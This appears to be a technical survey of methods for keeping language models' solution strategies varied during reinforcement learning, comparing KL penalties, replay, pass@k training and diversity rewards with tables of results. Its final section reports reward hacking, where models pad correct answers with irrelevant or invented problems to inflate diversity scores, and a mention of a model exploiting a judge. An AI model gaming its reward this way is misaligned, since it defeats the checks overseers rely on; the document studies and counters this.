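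In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated the loss of variety with a policy that chose among 300 possible responses. Two sets of responses were correct and earned the same reward. Each step drew 8, 16 or 32 responses and applied a GRPO-style update. Even when the two sets started equally likely, the policy drifted towards one of them as chance differences accumulated in how often each was drawn. The drift was generally worse when each step drew fewer responses.

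They then ran 900 simulations with various starting proportions and KL penalties. In 832 of them, one correct set fell below an average of one sample per step within 1,000 steps, and only 2.6% of those sets recovered in the next 200 steps. The rates may be quite different in a real model, as with the earlier logit calculation.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Maximising a right-or-wrong reward does not determine the mix of correct solutions, but sampling each solution in proportion to its reward does. If algebra and geometry each earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the target is an even split. If a reward model gives geometry only 0.8, the target is 56% algebra and 44% geometry, whereas the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.2 had an algebra-to-geometry ratio of 8:1.

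*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes reaching this target by dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. In the earlier logit calculation, algebra had a probability of 0.30 and geometry 0.10, so the divided rewards are 3.3 and 10, and the average over all attempts is 2. Algebra's logit then rises by 0.4, geometry's rises by 0.8, and the logit for wrong answers falls by 1.2. Under the ordinary reward, algebra's logit rose three times as fast as geometry's. With the divided rewards, geometry catches up, and the updates stop when each strategy has a probability of one half.

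Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flow of Reasoning*, pursue the same target with generative flow networks, a technique that chemists also use to propose varied molecules. They picture probability as water that flows from the question through the reasoning steps to the possible end states. Training adjusts the flow until the amount reaching each end state matches its reward. When only one path leads to a solution y, the error to reduce is

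(log(Z × π(y)) − log R(y))²,

where π(y) is the policy's probability of the solution, R(y) its reward and Z the total reward of all solutions. With two solutions worth 1 each, Z is 2. A policy that uses algebra 75% of the time and geometry 25% has an error of 0.16 on algebra and 0.48 on geometry. Both errors reach zero only at an even split.

Their main experiment used BlocksWorld, a planning task in which the model rearranges coloured blocks. They trained Llama-3-8B on 15 examples for each plan length and drew 40 plans for each six-step test problem. The model produced at least one correct plan for 78% of these problems, compared with 25% after PPO and 35% after imitation alone. Even with 40 attempts, it produced an average of only 1.33 different correct plans per solved problem, against 1.08 for PPO.

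Much of the accuracy gain came from two other parts of the method, a reward for promising intermediate steps and a local search that cut off the end of a good plan and completed it at random. Without them, accuracy on six-step problems was 30% and the number of different plans was 1.17, both much closer to the PPO results. On GSM8K, accuracy over four attempts was 57.4%, against 52.7% for imitation. Human readers counted 1.26 different solutions per problem, against 1.13.

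*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to long chains of thought. It starts from a target in which a solution's probability is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β now multiplies the reward instead of weighting a penalty. Algebra and geometry would then be equally likely. But in training, it multiplies this target by the solution's probability under the reference model. Apart from adjustments for length and for the spread of rewards in a group, the result is the formula for the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty. Two correct solutions of equal length therefore keep their 3:1 ratio, so any advantage over GRPO has to come from getting closer to this mixture in practice.

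On six maths tests, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% single-attempt accuracy after FlowRL, 43.3% after PPO and 38.3% after GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 35.6%, 32.0% and 32.5%. The larger model's ten-point lead with FlowRL over GRPO probably overstates the benefit. GRPO lowered that model's MinervaMath score from 27.0% before training to 19.0%, which suggests that the GRPO run went badly. FlowRL also depends on a correction for rollouts from a slightly older version of the policy. Without it, the smaller model averaged 26.7%, well below its score with GRPO.

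Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the variety of responses to AIME problems, and FlowRL's score was nearly double PPO's. GPT-4o-mini read all the responses, including wrong ones, so the score doesn't measure how many correct strategies the model had.

### Penalising the loss of a strategy

The usual KL penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the policy's own responses:

reverse KL = Σ π(y) × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

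A strategy that the policy has abandoned contributes almost nothing to this sum. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead:

forward KL = Σ π_ref(y) × log(π_ref(y)/π(y)).

Suppose the reference model uses algebra 75% of the time and geometry 25%, leaving wrong answers aside. If the policy cuts geometry to 1%, reverse KL is 0.24 and forward KL is 0.60. If it cuts geometry to one in a million, reverse KL rises only to 0.29, which is its limit, but forward KL rises to 2.9 and would keep growing as geometry became rarer. For this reason, researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

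Huang and colleagues prove that under a forward KL penalty, the best policy still puts almost all its probability on one strategy if the reward gap is large enough relative to β. By their formula, a reward gap of 0.2 at β = 0.05 changes the ratio of algebra to geometry from 3:1 to about 18:1. That is a much smaller shift than under reverse KL, which gives 164:1, but it still reduces geometry's share to about 5%. When rewards are equal, both penalties leave the ratio at 3:1.

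Covering everything that the reference model does includes covering its mistakes. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting the training problems into two sets. The starting model answers each problem eight times. Problems that it solves at least six or seven times, depending on the model, go into a preservation set, and the rest go into an exploration set. On the exploration set, the policy trains with the ordinary reward and no KL penalty. On the preservation set, it gets no reward, only a penalty for moving away from correct solutions that the starting model wrote. With forward KL, this amounts to imitating those stored solutions. A second version uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average.

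In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The training questions came from a collection called BIRD, and they used a second collection, Spider, to test the model on other databases. The table gives the percentage of questions solved. "One answer" means the model picks its most probable token at each step.

| Training | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
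|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On BIRD, forward and reverse KL gave almost the same results. The mass-covering penalties helped more on the unfamiliar databases, though they recovered less than half of what GRPO had lost at pass@16. They also protected skills unrelated to SQL. Before SQL training, the model averaged 60.4% on six maths tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. After training, it averaged 61.0% with forward KL and 48.5% with reverse KL.

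Li, Zhou and colleagues also tried putting every training question into both sets. Pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6%, higher than the starting model's score, but accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4%, lower than GRPO's. More rehearsal preserved more of the model's range but limited how much training could improve it.

Others dispute that forward KL is the better choice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that reverse KL worked better for maths, probably because forward KL kept the policy more random than was useful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reverse KL can protect old knowledge, because a policy that learns from its own samples can shift the responses it currently produces towards higher reward without disturbing the rest. That argument concerns forgetting across tasks,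 and a policy may keep its other skills while losing the geometric solution to the distance problem.

### Rewarding a set for one success

Another change to the objective gives credit to a set of k responses if at least one is correct. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, use this as the training reward. The average reward is then pass@k itself, 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its slope,

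k(1 − p)^(k−1),

shows how much a small improvement in p is worth. With k = 4, the slope is 2.9 for a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time. Ordinary training has a slope of 1 for both.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the numbers but not the pattern. Chen, Qin and colleagues derive the advantages over every possible set of k rollouts, without sampling the sets. If S is the share of sets that contain a correct rollout, each correct rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − S)/S). The table uses their formulas for eight rollouts in sets of four. It sums the absolute values of the eight advantages to measure how strongly the problem affects the update.

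| Correct rollouts out of eight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 5.3 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Pass@4 training | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary GRPO puts the most weight on problems that the policy solves half the time, and pass@4 training on those it solves a quarter of the time. When at least five of a problem's eight rollouts are correct, at most three are wrong, so every set of four contains a success and the problem has no effect on training. Pass@4 training therefore stops updating the policy on the easy problems that Yuan and colleagues blamed for most of the lost variety.

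But this reward, like pass@k, doesn't depend on which strategies the correct solutions use. The method encourages variety only indirectly, by weakening the updates that concentrate probability and by penalizing failed attempts less when another attempt succeeds.

Chen, Qin and colleagues tested it on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. The table shows pass@1 and pass@k for two Qwen2.5 models.

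| Training | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

Much of the smaller model's large gain came from code-breaking puzzles, where its pass@1 was 1.2% after ordinary training and 96.9% after the two-stage recipe. The larger model reached 95.8% on those puzzles with ordinary training alone, and its overall gain was small. Pass@k training seems to have helped the smaller model overcome a difficulty that the larger one didn't have.

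The researchers report, as evidence of exploration, that the model's wrong answers to maze problems were more varied than under ordinary training. This result concerns only final answers, so it does not show whether correct solutions used different strategies.

### Replaying solutions from the starting model

A developer can also store varied solutions before reward training and train the policy on them throughout. The policy then continues to learn from a geometric solution, for example, even when none of its own rollouts uses geometry.

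In *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026), the store comes from a search for different approaches. A language model lists possible approaches based on correct solutions from the starting model, including some that the samples don't contain. The search picks an approach it has not yet found for a question, then prompts the starting model with an existing solution to write a new one using that approach. Correct results go into a grid with one cell for each combination of approach and structure, and each cell keeps only the shortest solution. This search more than doubled the number of filled cells.

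During training, the policy minimises

0.95 × (GRPO loss) + 0.05 × (replay loss),

where the replay loss is lower when the stored solutions are more probable. The store covered 1,000 of the 5,000 BIRD questions used to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

Moussa and colleagues measure variety in strategies directly. They define a strategy by the structure of the SQL query, so joining two tables and nesting one query inside another count as different strategies. Their main measure, U@k, is the expected number of distinct correct strategies among k samples. If four attempts at the distance problem include two correct algebraic solutions, one correct geometric solution and one wrong answer, algebra appears in five of the six pairs and geometry in three, so U@2 is 5/6 + 3/6, or 1.33. U@k also rises when a model is right more often, whereas approach coverage (cov@N) counts strategies among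 correct solutions only.

Their other measure, strategy retention, is the share of the starting model's correct strategies that the trained model still produces. If the starting model solved a problem with both algebra and geometry, and the trained model solves it only with algebra, the trained model scores 50%. Even an unchanged model would usually score below 100%, because a strategy that appeared once in 128 samples may not appear in the next 128.

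EliteReplay retained 62% of strategies on BIRD and 60% on Spider, while the four methods it was compared with retained 30% to 39%. Those methods included ordinary GRPO, a bonus for varied meaning, and Li, Zhou and colleagues' forward-KL method, which did little better than GRPO here. A method that gives hard questions more weight came closest to EliteReplay on pass@128, solving 73.7% of BIRD questions compared with 74.8%, but it used only 6.2 distinct strategies per question compared with EliteReplay's 9.1.

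Two further experiments on BIRD separate the effect of the search from the effect of replay.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | U@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the store first, then GRPO | 56.9 | 68.5 | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary samples | 51.7 | 75.6 | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 52.5 | 74.8 | 9.1 |

Imitating the store beforehand produced no more strategies than plain GRPO, with a U@128 of 3.0 for both. Most of the gain comes from continued replay, even when it uses ordinary samples from the starting model, and the search adds 1.7 strategies. Replay lowers single-attempt accuracy by about four points compared with imitating the store first.

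The extra strategies were useful on AmbiQT, a set of questions with two valid readings. For example, "employees of a department" can mean current employees or everyone who ever worked there. In 128 attempts, EliteReplay covered both readings on 27.0% of questions, compared with 4.2% for GRPO and 14.2% for the best competitor. The starting model covered both on 37.0%, so training with EliteReplay still lost some variety.

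Constant replay can also hold a policy back. Li, Galhotra and Cardie's method, TAR (Targeted Adaptive Replay), replays a solution only when training has made it less probable. They sample 128 responses per problem from the starting model and keep up to three correct ones whose embeddings are far apart. Each stored solution then gets the weight

max(1 − exp(−b), 0),

where b is the average drop in the log-probability of its tokens. The weight is 0 if the solution is as probable as before, and 0.5 if its tokens have become half as probable on average. A similar weight directs the correction to the tokens that lost the most.

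They trained two small models on competition maths. With TAR, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 41.2% at pass@1 and 61.1% at pass@8 across six tests, compared with 37.9% and 60.2% with GRPO. With constant replay, it averaged only 37.6% and 59.3%. The share of distinct equations in its responses was 0.48 before training, 0.40 after GRPO and 0.43 after TAR, so TAR prevented somewhat less than half of the loss seen with GRPO.

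In the same experiments, two of the explicit diversity rewards lowered the model's average pass@1 score, from 36.7% before training to 33.0% with DQO and 23.8% with the unlikeliness reward. These results come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The rewards may need different settings at that size.

### Averaging model weights

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang and colleagues counter the loss of variety during imitation by averaging the parameters of two saved versions of a model, with equal weight on each. The first is saved after one pass through the imitation data, and the second at the end of that stage. The result is a single model of the same size, so sampling from it takes no more compute than before.

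On GSM8K, the averaged version of a 2-billion-parameter model had higher pass@1 and pass@k than the late version. Sampling the late version more randomly also raised its pass@k, but never to the averaged version's level, and made individual answers less accurate. On MATH-500, picking one answer from many samples worked 5 to 7% better with the averaged version.

Dang and colleagues explain the gain with an upper limit on average pass@k,

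1 − (E² + V)^(k/2),

where E is the average error rate and V is how much success rates vary between problems. More imitation lowered E but raised V, because the model came to solve some problems nearly always and others nearly never. For the two models compared earlier, which both had a pass@1 of 50%, the limit for four attempts is 94% when success rates are equal (V = 0) and 75% when they are all-or-nothing (V = 0.25). Averaging the weights lowered both E and V.

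The averaged model was also a better starting point for GRPO, reaching a higher pass@1 with less data than either the early or late version. But averaging doesn't change the reward stage. Dang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with several equally good strategies, REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty eventually converge to just one.

### Whether preserving strategies can produce new ones

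Supporters of explicit diversity rewards can accept these results and still object that a model needs strategies it didn't start with. Dang and colleagues' other theorem supports this objection by showing that REINFORCE with a KL penalty can't make a policy more varied among equally good strategies than it was at the start. *SAGE* (2026) likewise argues that training with reverse KL gains stability by limiting exploration to what the reference model already does.

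Most of the alternatives share this limit. FlowRL's target and the forward-KL penalty preserve the 3:1 ratio between equally rewarded strategies of equal length, whereas a bonus for difference can move it towards an even split. Li, Zhou and colleagues concede that their method depends on what the starting model can do. Li, Galhotra and Cardie concede that theirs can't directly restore a strategy missing from the store. If the starting model uses geometry once in 10,000 attempts, there is about a 1% chance that any of 128 samples will use it. Strategy retention also gives no credit for a new strategy.

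The objection also applies, less severely, to diversity rewards, because the policy has to sample a new strategy before a bonus can reinforce it. EliteReplay partly addresses this problem by searching for approaches that the initial samples lacked. The evidence on whether this extends the model's range is mixed. At 128 samples on BIRD, the starting model produced more distinct correct strategies than EliteReplay. On Spider, the chance that two samples were both correct and structurally different rose from 27.9% to 31.4%, but greater accuracy alone could have raised that figure.

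## Whether the added variety is in strategy or only in wording

Most of the diversity rewards described so far score the text of a solution, so a model can raise its score by rewriting one strategy in several ways. Four algebraic solutions to the distance problem in four notations would look varied, but none would help with a problem that algebra can't solve. To test whether trained models reword a single strategy like this, Lee and colleagues compared common measures of variety with human judgements, then counted the strategies in models trained with two of the diversity rewards.

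### What counts as a different approach

Under their definition, two correct solutions take different approaches if they differ in mathematical tools, setup or viewpoint. For example, defining an auxiliary function is a different setup from substituting directly. Differences in notation, layout or the amount of explanation don't count.

To test whether people can apply this definition, the researchers took 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. For each problem they chose four pairs of correct, model-written solutions. They judged that two of the pairs shared an approach and two didn't. Seventeen annotators labelled the 80 pairs without seeing those judgements, and each pair got two labels.

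The two labels agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%), and the researchers settled the other 16 themselves. Random guessing would give about 50% agreement, since half the pairs were of each kind. Agreement was 91% on algebra problems but only 67% on geometry and on counting and probability. Outside algebra, people often disagree about what counts as a separate strategy, which limits how precisely anyone can count strategies.

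### Why measures of text mislead

Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their strategy, because they restate the conditions, set up the same quantities and present the answer in the same way. In this study's median problem, the average word in a correct solution appeared in 61% of all the correct solutions. The part that reveals the strategy can be small by comparison, so solutions with different strategies can look alike. Paraphrasing, on the other hand, makes solutions with the same strategy look different.

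Shared setup text and different notation can make two solutions with the same strategy score as more different than two with different strategies. Suppose every solution contains 100 distinct pairs of adjacent words. A common measure defines the distance between two solutions as 1 minus the share of their distinct pairs that appear in both. If an algebraic and a geometric solution share 60 of their 140 distinct pairs, all from setup text, their distance is 0.57. If two algebraic solutions in different notation share only 50 of 150, their distance is 0.67.

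Lee and colleagues found both effects in real solutions. Word-pair distance and embedding distance were much worse at telling approaches apart on problems where solutions shared more text. They also had solutions reworded without changing the approach, for example by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. These local changes pushed solutions with the same approach further apart than the original solutions with different approaches.

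They then tested five measures on larger sets of solutions from three base models. Each test compared two sets of four solutions, one of which used one more approach than the other, and recorded how often the measure scored the more varied set higher. Guessing would succeed half the time. All five measures did well at telling one approach from two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four. They can therefore detect that a policy has collapsed to a single strategy, but they don't reliably show whether a policy with two strategies has gained a third.

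More elaborate measures didn't solve the problem. Reasoning Path Divergence, which compares summaries of each solution's steps, did no better overall than counting shared word pairs when the researchers compared solutions in pairs. Embedding distance did worst on all three models' solutions.

### Approach coverage after reward training

To count approaches at scale, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort the correct solutions to each problem into groups. Early versions of the prompt led it to separate solutions that differed only in notation, so in the final version the researchers told it to merge solutions when a difference was unclear. GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It disagreed with the label on only two of the 64 undisputed pairs, but on 10 of the 16 disputed pairs, which the researchers had ruled on themselves.

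They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH for 100 steps. Besides ordinary GRPO, they used DQO, which rewards dissimilar embeddings, and two versions of DIVER, which reward wording or equations that other responses don't share. They then drew 64 solutions to each of 150 problems and calculated cov@16, the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions.

With 16 solutions, this measure mostly reflects whether rare strategies still appear. A policy that uses algebra three times as often as geometry has a cov@16 of 1.99, almost the same as for an even split. At 24 to 1, the ratio from the earlier logit calculation, cov@16 is 1.48.

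The table shows coverage on the MATH problems and pass@32 on OlympiadBench.

| Training | 3B, cov@16 | 3B, pass@32 (%) | 7B, cov@16 | 7B, pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.302 | 60.3 | 1.956 | 66.5 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 64.4 | 1.761 | 71.7 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 63.9 | 1.508 | 66.2 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.519 | 65.9 | 1.524 | 72.2 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 66.7 | 1.573 | 71.1 |

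All eight trained models used fewer approaches than their base models. At 3 billion parameters, DQO and the equation version of DIVER kept slightly more approaches than plain GRPO. At 7 billion, none of the diversity rewards kept more approaches than GRPO, and each lost about twice as much coverage as GRPO did.

Pass@32 and coverage often moved in opposite directions. GRPO raised the smaller model's pass@32 by about four points while its coverage fell by 22%. The two measures come from different test problems, but a rise in pass@k is still weak evidence that a model has kept its strategies.

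The small leads over GRPO at 3 billion parameters did not hold up when the researchers trained each version with three random seeds and re-scored the original models with a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

| Training, 3B | Original run | Mean of three seeds (standard deviation) | Original run, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.302 | – | 2.129 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.707 (0.091) | 1.791 |
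| DQO | 1.853 | 1.690 (0.141) | 1.766 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.519 | 1.613 (0.088) | 1.756 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 1.753 (0.124) | 1.712 |

Across three seeds, DQO's lead disappeared and the equation version's lead shrank to less than half a standard deviation. Under the second judge, plain GRPO scored higher than all three diversity rewards. The judges' scores for the model trained with DIVER's wording reward differed by 0.24, more than most of the gaps between training methods. The drop from the base model is larger than this noise and appears under both judges, but the ranking of the trained models is not reliable, and at 7 billion parameters it is based on single runs.

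Training for longer reduced coverage further. After 200 steps, the 3-billion-parameter model's coverage was 1.450 with GRPO, 1.453 with DIVER's wording reward and 1.587 with DQO. DQO's higher coverage is hard to attribute to its diversity reward, because its pass@1 was only 25.9%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO. The DQO model may have kept more coverage because it learned less and so stayed closer to the base model.

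### Where DIVER's extra variety came from

DIVER did raise the quantities it rewards. Between steps 25 and 100, the wording of the solutions became more varied, and Lee and colleagues traced the source of this gain. If α is the share of pairs that take the same approach, average textual diversity is

α × (distance within approaches) + (1 − α) × (distance between approaches).

Measured variety can rise because solutions with the same approach differ more in wording, because solutions with different approaches differ more in wording, or because fewer pairs of solutions share an approach. The first of these accounted for 80.6% of the gain.

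That figure is less informative than it looks, because most pairs share an approach when one approach dominates. If a policy uses algebra 90% of the time and geometry 10%, 82% of pairs share an approach, so rewording that moved every pair apart equally would put 82% of the gain in same-approach pairs. The result therefore shows that little of the gain could have come from a broader mix of approaches, but not that wording varied more within approaches than between them.

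The analysis of equations doesn't have this weighting problem. The researchers compared sets of four solutions that all used one approach with sets that had two solutions from each of two approaches. Over training, the share of distinct equations rose sharply in the single-approach sets and stayed fairly steady in the mixed ones, which means the policy had learned to write the same method with different equations.

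### Whether more approaches help

Losing strategies would matter little if they made no practical difference. Lee and colleagues tested whether they do, without training any model. For each selected problem, they had several distinct plans and prompted a model to write solutions that followed each one. They then built equal-sized sets of candidate solutions from one, two or four plans. They chose the plans at random, so a single candidate was equally likely to be right however many plans its set used.

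One set of attempts can be more useful than another with the same average accuracy. Suppose a model always solves a problem with geometry and always fails with algebra. Its accuracy averages 50% whether it picks one method at random for two attempts or tries each method once, but the first approach produces a right answer only half the time, while the second always does.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 16 candidates, counted in three ways: whether the most common answer was right, whether the candidate that a separate reward model scored highest was right, and whether any candidate was right.

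| Selection | Qwen2.5-3B, one plan | Four plans | Llama-3.2-3B, one plan | Four plans | GPT-4o-mini, one plan | Four plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 58.1 | 64.9 | 45.0 | 57.4 | 65.2 | 71.6 |
| Highest-scored candidate | 67.0 | 72.7 | 46.5 | 54.9 | 72.6 | 78.8 |
| Any correct (pass@16) | 81.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 | 77.0 | 83.9 | 89.2 |

Four plans beat one in every case, by 4.5 to 12.4 points. In eight of the nine comparisons, eight candidates from four plans did better than 16 from one.

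GPT-5.2 wrote these plans, and the researchers kept only those that a small model could follow to a right answer. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, the gains from using four shrank to between 1.2 and 2.4 points, and the smallest gain could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't test a set in which all 16 candidates followed one plan worded in four ways, so varied prompt wording may explain part of the benefit. The experiment still gives good reason to want several strategies, at least on problems where the model can carry them out.

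### Tokens, wording and methods in another task

*REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between text and method in a task without solutions to check. Its model proposes changes that might speed up the training of a small language model, and it learned from the records of a public competition with the same goal. Each proposal belongs to one of five families: system code, optimiser, architecture, attention or loss function. The reward comes from a learned verifier that predicts how useful a change will be.

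They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model and tracked its variety at three levels: how unpredictable its next token was (token level), how many word pairs were distinct (surface level), and how evenly proposals spread over the families (method level). The table gives the changes over reward training for three of the seven methods they compared.

| Training | Token unpredictability | Distinct word pairs | Spread over families |
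|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −8.4% | −3.5% | −24.3% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unpredictable tokens | −15.3% | −5.6% | −26.6% |
| SPOD | −19.1% | −2.0% | +6.4% |

Zou and colleagues' own method, SPOD, labels each proposal with its family and lowers the reward of proposals from families that usually score well, except the best proposal in each.

SPOD's tokens became more predictable than GRPO's, yet its proposals were spread more evenly over the families, so token unpredictability was a poor guide to variety in method. Comparing rows in this way is safer than comparing the percentages within a row, which aren't on a common scale. The GRPO percentages, for example, don't mean that variety in method fell seven times as far as variety in wording.

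In one of their examples, the model's eight proposals for a test case covered three families before reward training. After GRPO, all eight concerned attention, but the change that had worked was a longer cooldown of the learning rate.

This narrowing probably has a different cause from the narrowing in maths, where every correct solution earns the same reward. Here the verifier scores some families higher than others on average, as a preference-trained reward model might score algebra above geometry. Making the verifier more accurate increased the share of the most common family from 49.1% to 62.5%, which is consistent with the earlier argument about reward gaps. On a second task, proposing changes to the compiler for the Rust programming language, GRPO narrowed the proposals much less, raising the largest family's share from 23.3% to 26.2%.

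SPOD's measured gains may depend on how proposals are labeled, because the evaluation used the same families as the reward. When Zou and colleagues re-sorted the proposals with two simpler classifiers, SPOD still covered more families than GRPO, but its lead fell from 0.79 families per test case to 0.46 and 0.25. The smaller lead is only weak evidence against the method, because noisier labels would shrink a real gain too.

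### Evidence that training can add strategies

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, report a reward that kept more strategies than GRPO in maths. Their method, VEPO, adds this quantity to GRPO's objective:

−Σ π(y) × log π(y), summed over correct solutions only.

In practice, it raises the probability of correct solutions, especially the least probable ones, and ignores wrong ones. The quantity also rises when a policy simply becomes more accurate, so Fu and colleagues measured strategies separately.

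They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method, GRPO and VEPO, and drew 32 solutions to every MATH-500 problem. On the 441 problems where both models gave at least eight correct solutions, they compared exactly eight from each. After removing the final answers, they grouped solutions with similar embeddings, using a threshold chosen to match human judgements. The average number of groups was 2.31 for GRPO and 2.68 for VEPO, a difference of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). The most common strategy's share was 68% for GRPO and 61% for VEPO.

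This is the best evidence so far that a diversity reward can preserve more strategies than GRPO, since matching the number of correct solutions rules out accuracy as the explanation. Its weakness is its use of embeddings, because Lee and colleagues found that paraphrasing easily makes them give misleading results. Fu and colleagues checked the grouping on held-out pairs and found a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. But if VEPO's solutions vary more in wording, the software could split a single strategy into two groups more often for VEPO than for GRPO. A second embedding model gave a similar difference, 0.31, but could have the same error. Reporting the error rate separately for each method would help settle the question.

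The strategy test also leaves out the starting model, so it can't show whether VEPO added strategies or only lost fewer of them. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, losing fewer strategies would be only a partial remedy, not a gain.

Hu, Wang and colleagues did include the starting model in their hand check. Their trained model covered more human methods than the starting model on four of 20 problems and the same number on the other 16. But they took 32 attempts from each model and then discarded the wrong ones. A model that is right more often has more correct solutions left, so a rare method is more likely to appear among them even if the model's mix of strategies hasn't changed. Cov@16 and the eight-solution comparison avoid this problem.

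### How far the coverage results extend

Lee and colleagues measured the loss of approaches in only two small models and on a selected set of problems. They kept problems with at least three approaches that a 4-billion-parameter model could follow. About a third of MATH problems and 49% of OlympiadBench problems passed this filter, but only 0.7% of the school problems in GSM8K did, so there is little variety in strategy to lose on most easy problems.

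The coverage test also used only problems that every 3-billion-parameter version solved at least 16 times in 64 attempts. The results therefore don't describe hard problems, where a rare strategy might be the only one that works. Since the test problems come from the same MATH collection as the training problems, some of the narrowing may be specific to problems the models had been trained on.

One might also object that Lee and colleagues did not develop DQO or DIVER and may have run them poorly. They took the method-specific settings from the official code, but they trained general base models with a small KL penalty, whereas DIVER's main experiments used a maths model and no penalty. The 7-billion-parameter DQO run looks especially doubtful. Its pass@32 ended slightly below the base model's, so its low coverage may be due more to a poor run than to the reward. The DIVER runs are harder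 to dismiss, because they matched or beat GRPO's pass@1 at both sizes and still lost approaches.

The study also didn't test every kind of diversity reward. DARLING and uniqueness-aware training use classifiers or judges that look for differences in method, so the failure of text-based rewards doesn't necessarily apply to them. Lee and colleagues did train one model with a judge's grouping as the reward, and it also lost coverage, but that failure involved the model exploiting the judge.

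In some tasks outside maths, strategies can be counted without a judge. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses the executable check that assigns the reward to tell distinct solutions apart as well. This is narrower than a judge's reading but takes less computing power. For database queries, Moussa and colleagues compared the structure of the code instead.

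## How models exploit a reward for variety

DIVER's models raised their diversity scores by rewriting the same method with new equations, but each solution was still an attempt at the problem. Models trained with other rewards have raised their scores with text unrelated to the problem.

### Padding after a correct answer

Chen and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on GSM8K with DQO, which rewards dissimilar embeddings, and measured quality only by checking the final answer. The model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text. In one example, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins, and the question asks for the total. The model correctly answered 110, then wrote an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and started to solve it.

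Padding works because the check uses only the final answer, while the embedding covers the whole response. Suppose four correct algebraic solutions to the distance problem have a pairwise similarity of 0.95. With a diversity weight of 1, each earns a bonus of 0.27. If one adds a paragraph about powers of 5 that lowers its similarity to the others to 0.4, its bonus rises to 0.63, while theirs rise only to 0.32. Switching to geometry could earn a similar bonus, but the policy might then get the answer wrong, a risk it avoids by adding text after a correct answer.

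Chen and colleagues tried to fix the reward by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response, so that off-topic text would shrink the bonus. The policy switched to padding its responses with text that resembled the prompt. When asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to over five days, it correctly answered 5, then added a made-up problem about walking Bobby's dog for two minutes per meal and gave 14 as the answer.

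That response contains two marked answers, so it can earn the correctness reward only if the check uses the first one. A stricter check would reject it, but the policy could still put its padding before the answer. Another possible fix is to measure variety only in the opening of each response, where padding at the end can't count. Hu, Zhang and colleagues tried windows of 200, 500 and 1,000 tokens in DIVER for a different purpose, and all gave worse test results than measuring the whole response.

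Chen and colleagues report that replacing DQO's answer check with a reward model that scored the whole response eliminated the padding, because irrelevant text lowered the quality score. This supports using learned reward models, since an answer check leaves everything except the answer free to change, and a diversity reward rewards the policy for changing it.

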